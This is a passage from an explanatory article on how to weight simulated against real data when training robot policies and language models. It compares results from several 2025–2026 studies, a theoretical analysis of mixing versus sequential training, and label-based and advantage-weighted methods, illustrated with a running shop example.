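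The best evidence that policies need this distinction comes from simulators that looked the same but had different physics. On two of the three tasks, policies did worse with these simulators than with simulators that also looked different, even though the ones that looked the same differed less overall. A visible difference probably helped the policy recognise which physics applied.

This suggests two changes to training: attach a label to each example that says whether it is real or simulated, and encourage the rest of the representation to be similar for both. On physical robots neither change helped on its own, but together they did:

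| Training | Success at each task's best α | Success averaged over three values of α |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 28% | 28% |
| Ordinary mixture | 51% | 39% |
| Mixture with labels and similarity training | 70% | 54% |

The first column exaggerates the benefit of mixing because Lei and colleagues picked the best of three weights after seeing the results. With 30 attempts per weight and task, luck affects which weight looks best. In the second column, which avoids this selection, the combined method still scores 15 points higher than the ordinary mixture.

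### When simulated data alone did better

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, report that adding real data didn't help in one case. They reconstructed a room from smartphone images and used the copy to generate demonstrations for a humanoid robot. The three tasks were carrying a banana to a basket, picking up a hat and putting it on a cabinet, and carrying a fruit basket while closing a cabinet door with a foot. Each policy made 20 attempts at each task on the physical robot.

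| Demonstrations per task | α | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real | 0 | 46.7% |
| 100 real and 400 simulated | 0.80 | 46.7% |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 0.89 | 53.3% |
| 800 simulated | 1 | 66.7% |

The policy trained on simulation alone succeeded 40 times out of 60 and the better mixture 32 times, whereas in the survey problem a mixture at the best α always beats both of its sources. The difference may be due to chance, since it is 13 percentage points with a margin of error of about 17.

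Yang and colleagues also didn't tune α. They tried the two values that follow from the number of demonstrations, but no value between 0.89 and 1, the range where the humanoid with the cup did best.

The researchers suspect that the difference between simulated and real images causes the problem, and a small experiment supports them. They trained the robot on 25 real demonstrations with the banana in the lower part of the table and 25 simulated ones with it in the upper part. In the upper part, the robot then succeeded in only two of five attempts, compared with four of five after training on the simulated demonstrations alone. The researchers then replayed the simulated movements on the physical robot to replace the simulated images with real ones. After training on the same actions with the new images, the robot succeeded in all ten attempts across both parts of the table.

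This result fits Lei and colleagues' explanation. If real images look very different from simulated ones, a policy that sees a real image may rely on the real demonstrations, and none of those reached the upper part of the table. But with five attempts per condition, the experiment is only weak evidence for this.

Mixing worked well in a similar project at Huawei. In *HyperSim*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a robot move objects between deep bins, allowing up to three tries. They also used realistic images of a reconstructed room, but set α only slightly below 1. With the pretrained model π0, the robot succeeded in 75% of 20 trials after training on simulated data alone, 70% after training on 35 real demonstrations alone and 95% after training on both. With ACT, a model without such pretraining, the figures were 25%, 60% and 80%. The two projects differ in too many ways to say why their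 results disagree, but a developer shouldn't assume that adding real data at an arbitrary weight will help.

### Synthetic text in language models

In studies of language-model pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, mixtures of original and synthetic data also tend to work best. The synthetic data in these studies is mostly web text that another model has rewritten, so it keeps much of the original's content. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), training on half original and half rewritten text raised average scores above those from the best original text alone, by 1.0 percentage point for a model with 1 billion parameters and 2.5 points for one with 7 billion. Training on rewritten text alone gave worse results than the best original text.

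*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that models trained on a mix of synthetic and original web text did better than models trained on synthetic text alone, for every rewriting prompt it tested. Most of the improvement was in understanding ordinary language, where models trained only on synthetic text did poorly. Even low-quality web pages gave competitive results after rewriting, as long as they were mixed with good original text.

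The best share of simulated data can depend on what is measured. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), most question-answering scores peaked at about 75 billion tokens of synthetic text, but the model kept getting better at predicting ordinary text as the amount grew. A shop could face the same problem if one value of α gave the most accurate refunds and another gave the most natural replies.

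### Mixing or training in sequence

A developer can also train on simulated data first and real data afterwards. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) compares the two approaches theoretically. In its setup, real and simulated examples have the same inputs, but the simulated answers follow a slightly wrong rule. Training uses each example once and adjusts the model's parameters a little each time.

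If the simulated share stays fixed, the model's error never falls below a limit proportional to α²b², where b² now measures the difference between the right and wrong rules. Adding more real and simulated data doesn't remove this limit. Dohmatob and colleagues named this effect strong model collapse. Training on simulated data first and real data second avoids it, because the simulated data affects only the starting point of the second stage, and its influence fades as the model learns.

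The survey example shows why a fixed weight is harmful. If the shop kept α at 0.33 while its real responses grew from 100 to 10,000, its error would fall only to 0.023, while real data alone would give 0.001. If the shop recalculated α, it would get 0.005, and mixing in the simulated data would do no harm.

Training in sequence makes a similar adjustment automatically. Suppose the shop starts with the simulated averages and moves its estimate 1.1% of the way towards each new real response. After 100 responses, the simulated averages still have 33% of the weight (0.989^100), and the error is 0.071, close to the 0.067 of the best mixture. After 1,000 responses, they have almost no weight. The steps should shrink over time, as they do in Li and Zou's analysis, or the estimate will keep shifting with the latest responses.

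Sequencing therefore still requires tuning. The size and number of the real steps replace α, and the shop has to choose them using held-out real data. If the steps are too small, the simulator's bias remains, and if they are too large, training erases what the model learned from the simulation. Li and Zou also show that whether starting with simulated data beats using real data alone depends on the amount of simulated data, its noise and how wrong the simulator's rule is.

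The theory covers linear models with the same inputs in both sources, so it doesn't include the benefit of simulating new situations. That benefit could favour mixing. If the real conversations contain no swapped parcels, a long final stage on real data might make the agent forget how to handle them, while a mixture would still include examples. DreamGym worked well with a short period of real training after simulated practice, but its designers compared this sequence with real training alone, not with a mixture.

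### Combining demonstrations, trials and corrections

A single α is not enough when the real data varies in quality. A robot's records may include expert demonstrations, its own successes and failures, and moments when a person took over to correct it. If each source had a fixed weight, the robot's best and worst attempts would count equally as examples.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence addressed this in 2025 with π*0.6, a model trained on all of these kinds of real data. Training starts with demonstrations. The robot then attempts tasks on its own, and a person sometimes takes control to correct a mistake. A second model learns from these runs to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. The system labels an action as good if it leads to a better result than this second model predicted, and it always labels human corrections as good.

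The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with the label as an extra input. The developer sets the label to "good" when the policy is in use. The company reported that this more than doubled the amount of work done per hour on some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. The method of Lei and colleagues uses labels in a similar way. In both methods, the policy can learn from inferior data without treating it as an example to follow.

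Hou and colleagues weight individual actions instead. Their robots learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. One model estimates how much better or worse each action is than what usually happens in the same situation. This difference is called the advantage, A. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, each with a weight of exp(βA), where β is a constant. With β = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as an average one, and one with an advantage of −1 counts 0.37 times as much.

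The researchers varied the proportion of failed runs in three tasks in which robots worked together:

| Successful to failed runs | Supermarket | Industrial sorting | Chemistry laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 to 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Equal numbers worked best, though if each success rate comes from ten attempts, most of the differences are one or two successes. The failures probably help the model estimate which actions to avoid, as they did for the robot hands that learned from pairs of continuations.

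The shop could similarly label each training conversation as real or simulated and as good or bad, then run the agent with the labels "real" and "good". The evidence that this works comes from robots, whose camera images contain many clues about which source an example came from. A text conversation may contain fewer clues, which would make an explicit label more useful, but the shop would have to test this on its own customer conversations.
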